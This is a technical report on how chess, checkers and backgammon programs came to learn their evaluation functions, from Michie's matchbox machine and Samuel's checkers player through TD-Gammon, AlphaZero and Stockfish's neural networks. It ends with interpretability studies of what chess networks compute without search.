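A program could misjudge many six-piece endings and still lose almost nothing in such a match, so this result doesn't show that Stockfish 17.1 evaluates all of them correctly. A table improves the score only if the search reaches one of its positions, the exact result changes the program's move, and the new move changes the outcome of the game. In self-play the opponent uses the same evaluation, so it may miss the same winning chance and leave the mistake unpunished.

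Reading the tables also takes time. The earlier tests kept them in memory, while the one with version 17.1 read them from a fast solid-state disk, so the last two results aren't strictly comparable. In the discussion that Uski (2025) started in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Ronald de Man suspected that the delay is now very small, because disks are faster and the network takes longer to evaluate a position. Uski had found a larger effect in matches that began directly from endings, where using the tables hurt results for up to about 1,000 games, until the computer had copied them into memory.

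Jörg Oster wondered in the same thread whether the openings hid a benefit from the tables, since the games start with one side close to winning. Nearly 45 per cent of the games still ended in draws, so the tables could still have affected the results. Oster also pointed out that the match mainly tested the tables of results and gave little evidence about those that guide the program towards a win in difficult rook and queen endings.

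Slower games seem to reduce the gain further. With a development version of Stockfish 10, six-piece tables added 20 points in ten-second games and about 11 in one-minute games, presumably because the longer search solved more of the endings without them. Four-piece tables added nothing measurable. Five-piece tables added nine points and took up 939 MiB of storage, a figure dangi12012 gives in *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain*. Going from five pieces to six added another eleven points and increased the storage to 149 GiB.

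## Evaluation learned from games

Training, rather than a programmer, set the weights in the network that strengthened Stockfish 12. Researchers had used training to set parts of game programs since the 1950s, but how much the designer still supplied varied widely. Donald Michie's matchbox machine for tic-tac-toe had no evaluation function. Arthur Samuel gave a checkers program a list of features, and the program learned their weights. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a network with random weights.

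### Learning from results alone

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a machine that plays tic-tac-toe using 287 matchboxes, one for each position the opening player can face, treating rotations and reflections as the same. (The ply-by-ply counts give 304.) Each box contains coloured beads, with a colour for every free square. To choose a move, the operator shakes and tilts the box for the current position, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front gives the square. After a win, the operator adds three beads of the chosen colour to each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator adds one, and after a loss, removes the chosen bead.

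The box for the opening move starts with four beads of each colour, and the boxes for later moves start with three, two and then one. Results therefore affect late moves more than early ones. A win raises the chance of repeating the opening move from 33 to 47 per cent, and the chance of repeating the machine's fourth move from 33 to 67 per cent. Michie reasoned that a later choice is probably more responsible for the result.

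In the position where squares 1, 2 and 4 are free and O threatens to complete a diagonal on square 1, exhaustive search showed that blocking on square 1 draws and the other two moves lose. The matchbox starts with one bead for each free square. The machine could try square 4, and O could overlook the diagonal.

| What happens | Result for the machine | Beads for squares 1, 2 and 4 | Chance of blocking next time |
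|---|---|---|---|
| New box | – | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| Square 4, and O overlooks the diagonal | Win | 1, 1, 4 | 17% |
| Square 4, and O completes the diagonal | Loss | 1, 1, 3 | 20% |
| The same again, three times | Three losses | 1, 1, 0 | 50% |

One blunder by O makes a losing move the machine's favourite, and it takes four losses to remove it. The search needed only six leaves and no games, because it assumed O would find the diagonal. The beads record what has worked against the machine's actual opponents. The preference they produce is a judgement, since neither the rules nor a completed calculation supports it. Against someone who often misses diagonals, the losing move might win more games than the minimax choice.

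Michie also had a computer simulate the machine at about a game a second. The simulation multiplied the odds of the moves the winner had played. A multiplier of 2, for example, turns odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, raising the move's probability from 40 to 57 per cent. When both sides learned, they came close to expert play after a few hundred games. When one side learned against random play, it did not become infallible in either of two runs. Michie thought the multipliers were probably too strong, so that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions". The next version compared each result with the average of earlier ones, so a draw raised the odds of a player's moves if that player usually lost and lowered them if the player usually won.

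Michie still had to decide how much a result should count, and he supplied the rules and the symmetries of the board, but no one told the machine how good the corners or the centre were. Each box stands for one position, and experience with it has no effect on any other box, so the method would be impractical for checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

### Features given, weights learned

In a larger game, a program has to apply its experience to positions it has never met. Samuel's checkers program did this with features. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two learning methods for the program, which usually searched at least three plies, went deeper when captures were pending, and scored the leaves with a weighted sum like Shannon's.

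The simpler method was rote learning. The program stored positions from its games together with the scores that the search had backed up to them. If a later three-ply search reached a stored position as a leaf, it used the stored score, which already rested on three plies of search, so the program was in effect looking six plies ahead along that line. It could then store the new result, and another game might extend the lookahead to nine plies.

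Samuel's program could move from one won position to another without ever finishing the game, like a chess program that looks up only results in an endgame table. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for every ply it was passed up the tree, so that the program preferred quick wins and slow losses. Several earlier attempts at learning had failed because they didn't deal with this problem properly.

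The program eventually kept about 53,000 positions, discarding those it seldom used. It played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement there would take at least twenty times as many positions, and rated the program a better-than-average novice.

Rote learning made the search deeper but didn't change the evaluation, which was a formula with four terms. Samuel had chosen it by testing several formulas on published games. If the program rated 60 legal alternatives below the published moves and 20 above them, the formula scored (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) = 0.5. The worst formula scored 0.2 and the chosen one about 0.6. Expert play therefore influenced the program even though Samuel had avoided giving it standard openings.

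The other method changed the weights. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its evaluation after every move, while a second copy, Beta, kept the same evaluation throughout a game. When Alpha did better, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. When Alpha did worse several times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had got stuck.

To decide how to adjust the weights, Alpha compared its evaluation of the position at its previous move with the score that the search now backed up to the current position:

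$$
\delta=\text{backed-up score now}-\text{evaluation one move earlier}
$$

If $\delta$ was positive, the earlier evaluation had probably been too low. Terms that had counted in Alpha's favour should have had more weight, and terms that had counted against it should have had less. The program kept a correlation for each term, based on how often the term's sign agreed with the sign of $\delta$, and set the weights from these correlations. If a term has a correlation of 0.30 and the program averages over 16 cases, one more agreement raises the correlation to 0.34 and a disagreement lowers it to 0.22.

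This assumes that search improves on the evaluation, which is usually true in checkers but not in every game. The program also compares its scores only with its own later scores, so a formula that gave every position the same score, such as the number of squares on the board, would match perfectly. Samuel prevented this by fixing the term for piece advantage, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. A king was worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Reversing the sign of this term would have trained the program to lose its pieces. All the other weights depended on this preference, which fits Samuel's argument in 1960 that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer.

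Samuel also supplied 38 other terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. Here are some of them in simplified form:

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Centre control | Pieces on eight central squares |
| Back row bridge | Whether a side holds two key squares on its back row while the opponent has no kings |
| Exposure | Pieces with an empty square on either side along a diagonal |
| Mobility | Squares to which a side can move |
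| Hole | Empty squares with three or more of a side's pieces around them |

Of the 38 terms, 27 were simple measurements and the rest combined two of them, such as mobility and centre control. If a term repeatedly had the lowest correlation, the program moved it to the reserve list and tried another. Samuel called the list "redundant and incomplete". Some terms were loosely based on expert play, and others were discovered by accident. Samuel couldn't define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and he had no satisfactory way for the program to invent terms itself.

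Opponents' blunders misled the early version, because they could make $\delta$ positive even when the earlier evaluation had been right. Samuel therefore made positive values of $\delta$ change the weights less than negative ones. After 28 games in the first series of tests, people described the program as a better-than-average player, although it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

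The program's reputation soon exceeded its strength. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints Schaeffer's account of the game, notes that Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship. Nealey lost a drawn position by moving his last back-row piece, and the program later blundered in a way that would have let him draw. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world championship. In 1967, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported much better results from tables of feature combinations than from the weighted sum, but the program still couldn't outplay masters.

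### Copying a stronger program

Samuel's Alpha learned mostly from its own scores. In *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2008) instead trained a chess program on scores from a better one. The mentor, Falcon, was a grandmaster-strength program with more than 100 evaluation parameters. The program they trained, Maestro, used the same search but had fewer than 40 parameters.

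The researchers discarded Maestro's hand-tuned weights and generated 1,000 random sets. In each generation they compared every set's scores with Falcon's on 1,000 positions from grandmaster games. Sets with a smaller average difference had a better chance of passing on their weights, and random mutations added variety. After 300 generations, which took 442 seconds, the best set's scores differed from Falcon's by an average of 0.28 pawns, and by 0.30 pawns on positions kept out of the training.

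| | Evolved weight | Relative to a pawn | Shannon's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 322 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Bishop | 323 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Rook | 478 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Queen | 954 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Doubled pawn | −21 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Isolated pawn | −10 | −0.12 | −0.5 |
| Backward pawn | −3 | −0.04 | −0.5 |

The pawn's value looks low partly because other terms give extra credit for advanced and passed pawns.

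Over 300 games, the evolved Maestro scored 67.5 per cent against the hand-tuned version. The two versions had the same features and search, so the difference came from the weights alone, which the programmers had evidently set badly. Against Falcon, the evolved version scored 49.5 per cent. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (David, Koppel and Netanyahu, 2017) reports a later match of 1,000 games in which it scored 54.5 per cent, putting it about 31 Elo points ahead. A random set of weights scored 1 per cent against Falcon.

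The researchers suggest two reasons why a copy might beat the original. Its shorter evaluation function is faster to compute, so it can search more. The scores Falcon supplied for training also came from two-ply searches, so the copy's formula included some of what Falcon found by looking ahead. The copy's evaluation still came from Falcon, and Falcon's came from the people who had written and tuned it.

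### TD-Gammon

A backgammon program depends heavily on its evaluation because dice make deep search impractical. There are 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so every ply multiplies the possibilities by about 420. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. In the first experiments, its only inputs were the numbers of each player's pieces at each location. Hidden units combined these inputs, and the outputs estimated the chances of each result.

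The network chose the moves for both sides, always picking the position with the best expected result for the player who was moving. After every ply, the program adjusted the weights $w$ with the temporal-difference rule:

$$
w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k
$$

$Y_t$ is the network's prediction at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how much a small change in each weight would change an earlier prediction. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

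Suppose, for simplicity, that each position has a single weight, equal to the predicted chance that White will win. Let $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The predictions are 0.50 for one position and 0.60 for the next, and then White wins.

1. The prediction rises by 0.10 between the two positions, so the program raises the first prediction by 0.01, to 0.51.
2. The win counts as 1, which is 0.40 above the second prediction. The program raises the second prediction by 0.04, to 0.64, and the first by half as much, to 0.53.

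In the real network, all positions share the same weights, so a correction also changes the scores of positions that have never come up, which Michie's matchboxes could not do. Like Samuel's method, the learning rule moves an earlier score towards a later one, but the last adjustment in every game uses a result set by the rules of the game. Tesauro therefore didn't need to fix a term for material.

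The network started with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of plies. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and avoid leaving its own exposed. With 40 hidden units and 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. Some of the new network's weights formed patterns roughly matching features a person might have chosen.

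TD-Gammon's best-known results came after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs. The table shows how the improved versions did against leading human players.

| Version | Games | Points won or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0, with more training and a two-ply search | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 |

These matches are too short to measure small differences in a game with so much luck. But experts who studied the games were also impressed. Kit Woolsey, one of the highest-rated players in the world, wrote that the program's strength lay in positions "where judgment, not calculation, is the key". He still found mistakes in positions where a person could calculate the best play.

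TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For thirty years, experts had used an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to put a piece on a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon rated separating the two pieces at the back more highly, and by 1995 nearly all top players had switched to that move. Part of the evidence for it came from rollouts, in which TD-Gammon played out each option thousands of times with different dice. The rollouts depended on the program's own play, but some players who adopted the new move also had notable tournament successes.

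TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is often more than the difference between a good move and the best one. But similar positions had similar errors, which largely cancelled out when the program compared moves. Sadikov and colleagues found a similar effect with minimax in the rook endgame.

The learning rule may not explain all of this success. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* describes a competitive backgammon program trained without temporal-difference learning. Pollack and Blair started with all weights at zero and used simple hill-climbing, which tries small changes and keeps those that help. Backgammon seems to suit self-play. Tesauro pointed out that dice lead the program into varied positions and help ensure that games end, and that small changes in a position usually change the chance of winning only slightly.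 Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver describe lingering disappointment that several attempts had failed to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and Othello.

### AlphaZero

Self-play succeeded in chess about two decades later, with far more computing power. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately with almost the same settings. Its network outputs a value $v$ and a policy $\mathbf p$. The value estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy gives each move a probability, which helps guide the search. AlphaZero thus learned replacements for both of Shannon's hand-written functions, $f(P)$ for scoring positions and $h(P,M)$ for selecting moves.

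AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, favouring moves with a high average value, a high probability and few visits so far. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself with the current network, running a search before each move.
2. It scores each finished game as $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. It adjusts the weights to bring $v$ closer to $z$, and $\mathbf p$ closer to $\boldsymbol\pi$, the move probabilities that the search produced.
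4. It uses the new weights in the next games.

The adjustment reduces a loss function:

$$
l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2
$$

The last term penalises large weights $\theta$. If $v$ is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. If $\mathbf p$ gives two moves probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent but the search gives them 25 and 75 per cent, the second term is 0.81. It would fall to 0.56 if $\mathbf p$ matched the search. Training therefore moves the value towards the game's result and the policy towards the search probabilities, and both guide the next search.

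AlphaZero trained on chess for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, which took about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) also reported a longer match with slower games.

| | 2017 report | 2018 report |
|---|---|---|
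| Time | One minute a move | Three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |
| Positions a second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions a second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero also played 1,200 games from twelve popular human openings. It won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, so its lead didn't depend on a few favourable openings.

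The Stockfish version in these matches had a hand-written evaluation, but the programs also differed in search and hardware, so the matches don't show how much the learned evaluation contributed. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did far more arithmetic on each, so the position count understates its total work. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

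DeepMind (2018) said that AlphaZero's algorithms "know nothing about the game beyond the basic rules". The designers didn't supply piece values or openings, but they did make other choices:

| Choice | What AlphaZero's designers supplied |
|---|---|
| Value of results | +1, 0 and −1, with the average as the goal |
| Inputs and outputs | Grids for the pieces, and a code for every possible move |
| Network | The convolutional design of AlphaGo Zero, the company's earlier Go program |
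| Search | Monte Carlo tree search, with settings kept from AlphaGo Zero |
| Exploration | Random noise, scaled to the typical number of legal moves |
| Training | The loss function, the learning rate and the number of steps |

The value of a draw affects how the program plays because the search averages values. With a draw at 0, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. If the designers had set the draw at −0.2, the program would have preferred the gamble. The rules of chess rank a draw above a loss and below a win, but they don't place it exactly halfway between them.

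AlphaZero's designers supplied less than Michie in one respect, because they didn't treat rotated or reflected boards as equivalent. AlphaGo Zero had used these symmetries to generate eight times as much training data from its games. AlphaZero didn't use them and still won 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

### Stockfish's neural evaluation

An alpha-beta program that examines millions of positions a second needs a much faster network than AlphaZero's. Yu Nasu introduced one for shogi in 2018, and the programmer Nodchip built it into a version of Stockfish the following year, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the project. The network's name, NNUE, reverses the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

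Each input records whether a certain kind of piece is on a certain square while the player's own king is on another. Stockfish 14 had 11 kinds of piece, 64 squares for the piece and 64 for the king, which made 45,056 inputs for each side, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. At most 32 of a side's inputs are active at once, because the board holds at most 32 pieces. The network can give a knight on f5 different weights depending on whether the king is on g1 or c1. The designers chose to include the king's square in every input, and training determined how it affected the evaluation.

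The first layer of the network adds up a list of weights $W_i$ for each active input $i$, starting from a constant list $b$:

$$
h=b+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}W_i
$$

If White moves a knight from g1 to f3, only two inputs change for each side. The program can update the previous sum:

$$
h_{\text{new}}=h-W_{\text{knight on g1}}+W_{\text{knight on f3}}
$$

With 30 pieces on the board, calculating the sum from scratch means adding 30 lists, while the update takes one subtraction and one addition. A capture requires another subtraction. When a king moves, all the inputs for its own side change, so the program must recalculate that half. In *NNUE*, Näf calls the stored sum an accumulator.

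According to Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, the first networks learned from search scores for millions of positions, and the neural evaluation beat the hand-written one by 93 Elo points in a 60,000-game match. This result falls within the rough estimate of 80 to 140 points from comparing Stockfish 11 with Stockfish 12, and it is better evidence because the match compared the evaluations directly.

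This kind of training resembles Maestro's imitation of Falcon. The search looks several plies ahead, and the network learns to predict the resulting score from the position alone. If the search uses a hand-written evaluation at its leaves, the network also learns the preferences of the people who wrote it, and these can remain in the program after the network replaces the hand-written code.

Some training targets combine search scores with game results. *sable chess net*, the description of a small hobby network, gives this formula:

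$$
\text{target}=0.9\,\sigma(s/400)+0.1\,r
$$

Here $s$ is the search score, $r$ is the result, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. If wins, draws and losses count as 1, 0.5 and 0, a position scored +100 has a target of 0.61 after a win, 0.56 after a draw and 0.51 after a loss. The designer has to decide how much to trust the search relative to the result. The designer of this network also left out positions in which the side to move was in check or the best move was a capture, because the network could not search through the tactics.

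### Where Stockfish 18's judgement comes from

In 2026 the Stockfish project announced version 18, whose network has additional inputs for threats between pieces. The earlier inputs recorded only where the pieces were, and the network had to compute which ones were under attack. That is difficult for a small network, because a bishop attacks a distant knight only if the squares between them are empty. People chose to add threats as inputs, as they had chosen to include them in the old hand-written evaluation, but they no longer had to decide how much each threat was worth.

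The new training process can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish's network therefore learns from Lc0's judgements. Lc0 learned to make those judgements by playing games against itself, using computing power contributed by volunteers.

Stockfish 18 also corrects the network's scores during a search, using a record called Correction History. If the network gives several positions with the same pawn structure a score of about +50, but searching further keeps producing about +10, the program can lower its score for other positions with that structure. Samuel's $\delta$ also measured the difference between an evaluation and a search result, but Samuel's program used it to change the weights, while Stockfish's correction leaves the network unchanged.

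Suppose Stockfish 18 gives up a knight for an attack because it scores the resulting positions at +60. The table shows where that preference came from.

| Part of the score | Where it came from | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Searches of similar positions during play | Which similarities to track |
| Network weights | Training that included Leela's evaluations | Which data and training stages to use |
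| Leela's evaluations | Self-play games and searches | The network, the search and the value of each result |
| Network inputs | The position on the board | To describe it by piece locations and threats |

Nobody had to decide how much the attack was worth, or even that an attack could be worth a knight. The search still affects the choice of move because it determines which positions the program scores and how it compares them.

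Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17. The announcement gives only this combined figure, so it doesn't show how much came from the threat inputs, the training data or the changes to the search.

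## Testing what evaluation networks know without search

Evaluation networks often learn from scores produced by a search, so a network might do little more than compress the results of past searches, or it might encode preferences that those searches didn't supply. Matches between complete engines can't show which is true, because the network and the search both contribute to every move. Researchers have instead switched off the search to measure how well a network plays alone, altered the numbers inside the network to find out what its choice of move depends on, and trained opponents to steer it into positions it evaluates wrongly.

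### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in about 530 million positions, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute.

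The largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes a position and one legal move, and predicts the player's chance of winning after that move. To play, the program gets a prediction for each legal move, about 30 on average, and picks the move with the highest one. It never generates the opponent's replies, so any allowance for them has to be in the network's predictions.

The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. It hadn't simply memorised the answers. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, and with 57 training scores for every parameter, the network could not store each score separately.

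The same network was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions where a program would play on, that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also held a tournament that included other networks with and without search.

| Player | Tournament rating |
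|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy, without search | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero's value, without search | 1,992 |
| Leela's policy, without search | 2,292 |
| The 270-million-parameter network | 2,299 |
| Leela's value, without search | 2,418 |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations a move | 2,470 |
| Stockfish 16 with 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |
| Leela with 400 simulations a move | 2,858 |

Even a small search raised Leela 440 rating points above its value network alone, and AlphaZero 478 points above its own. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a much wider range for a single network, from a rating of 1,658 with the policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points.

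Two of the transformer's failures come from information its designers left out. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It also plays indecisively when it is winning. The researchers sorted the winning chances into 128 bands and put every forced mate at 100 per cent, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same target. The network could therefore move from one won position to another without making progress, as Samuel's checkers program once did. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, the program used Stockfish to choose among them, so its games on Lichess weren't entirely free of search.

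The word "grandmaster" is also open to dispute. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid it because nearly all the evidence from games against people comes from online blitz, and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. A network's rating also depends on its opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess network that follows style instructions, rates the 270-million-parameter network at 2,505 from games against a weakened Stockfish. A version half the size scored higher, at 2,584, although it had been weaker in the original tests. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the large network falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. The rules for moving the pieces are almost the same, so much of the network's skill seems to depend on positions that resemble its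 training games.

### What search scores teach a network

Suppose White has a knight fork that wins Black's queen in three plies. Material is still level, so a piece count rates the position as even. Stockfish's search finds the capture and returns, say, +900 centipawns, which the formula in the transformer study converts to a 96 per cent chance of winning. The network has to learn to assign that 96 per cent to the position before the capture.

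In this sense the network does store the results of search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on Leela's networks, describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm. But Stockfish uses its own network to score the positions where its search stops, so the transformer also learns Stockfish's judgement. Even a perfect copy would still be judging most positions, because they have not been calculated to a definite result.

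Leela's policy learns to match how a search divided its visits among the moves. Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why this prepares a network poorly for playing without search. The visit counts are only a rough guide to which move gives a searchless player the best chance. A network playing alone also reaches different positions from those in its training games, where a stronger player, using search, chose the moves. They therefore trained a Leela network further on games it played against itself without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 Elo points, so the strength of these networks depends on more than finding combinations.

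Leela's networks have learned some things that are hard to get from search. In a fortress, the weaker side has a set-up that the opponent can never break down. A search that counts material keeps scoring the attacker as ahead, because the attacker can shuffle pieces for longer than the search can look ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* includes a fortress where one network rated the position as drawn and found the only drawing move. This is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often the network gets fortresses right.

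Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, reduced the use of a network to a very simple operation. Their program, SOLIS, turns each position into a list of numbers $z$. Training on 5 million positions scored by Stockfish pulls the lists for positions with similar scores together. The researchers then average the lists for positions White is certain to win ($\mu_W$) and for those Black is certain to win ($\mu_B$), and use the direction from one average to the other as an "advantage vector":

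$$
\vec a=\frac{\mu_W-\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_W-\mu_B\rVert},\qquad \text{score}(z)=z\cdot\vec a
$$

If each list has two numbers, for example, $\mu_W=(0.8,\,0.3)$ and $\mu_B=(-0.4,\,-0.6)$ give $\vec a=(0.8,\,0.6)$. A move leading to $(0.6,\,0.8)$ then scores 0.96 and one leading to $(1,\,0)$ scores 0.8, so White prefers the first.

The researchers call this planning in the space of positions, but the vector works as an evaluation function. SOLIS combines it with an ordinary minimax search of up to five plies that keeps the three best-scoring moves at each step. The program became stronger with every extra ply, and at five plies its estimated rating was above 2,500. A second version subtracts $\mu_B$ from $z$ before scoring, and Hamara and colleagues report that this added 10 to 30 points for the larger of their two networks. As the formula stands, the subtraction shifts every score by the same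 amount and can't change the move minimax picks, so the gain is probably due to chance or some other difference between the two versions.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that chooses a move in one pass may still do something like a search within that pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the full network solved but a weaker Leela network could not.

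In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two plies later. The researchers tested this by a method called activation patching:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct first move.
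2. They make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that spoils the solution, and run the network again.
3. They return to the original puzzle, replace the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position, and let the network finish.
4. They measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The researchers chose alterations that greatly affected the full network but barely affected the weaker one, to isolate what made the full network stronger.

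They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the third ply reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would take 50 per cent to about 37.

A second test cut connections instead of replacing numbers. One component in the twelfth layer has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. Cutting only the one that carries information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. A small separate model, trained to predict the third ply's square from the network's internal numbers, was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for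 a copy of the network with random weights.

These results show that information about a later move affects the present one, at least in hard puzzles that the network solves. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network also compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of information about the fifth and seventh plies. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing a later square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. Cruz says that the evidence isn't enough to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. However, the same component seemed to handle similar patterns of moves at different distances from the present, and there is no obvious reason why a store of memorised positions would work like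 that.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same kind of Leela network by reading off the move it would play if it stopped after each layer. These moves were weak through most of the layers, with a rating of 351 at the input, 1,082 after eleven of the fifteen layers and 2,268 at the end.

In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer of Leela's network produced the right move but the final output did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these cases, and the network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68 per cent. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. The patching and cutting tests gave similar results to before, so the look-ahead still seemed to be working. Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of cases.

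The later layers gave more weight to king safety and the opponent's threats, and less to attacking. To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers changed the numbers near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right, so the change did more than recover answers that earlier layers had found.

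The search that generates Leela's training targets would have put 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles, so a network that copied the search faithfully would solve them. Leela's network fails because a general tendency to favour safe moves overrides a better move it has already computed. This tendency is judgement in the sense used in this report, and probably good judgement in most games, since winning sacrifices are far rarer in ordinary play than in puzzles.

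Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found an extreme case in a newer Leela network. White had a mate in one with the queen, which a one-ply search would have found, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced this error to too much weight on defensive considerations around White's pawn on g2.

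### Probing for human concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it had no human games to learn concepts such as king safety from. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network developed them anyway. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, and they wrote another 116 for features such as forks and pins.

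A probe is a simple formula that tries to recover a concept from the network's internal numbers. For a layer with numbers $z$ it predicts

$$
\hat c=w\cdot z+b
$$

The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ on up to 100,000 positions from human games, forcing most of the weights to zero, and tested the probe on new positions. They scored it by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. If the true values are 0, 10 and 20 and the probe predicts 2, 10 and 18, $r^2$ is 0.96. As controls, they fitted probes to the network's raw input and to a concept made of random numbers.

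AlphaZero trained for a million steps in this study, and many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps. The researchers also predicted the network's value output from a few concepts to measure how much weight each carried at different stages. Material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

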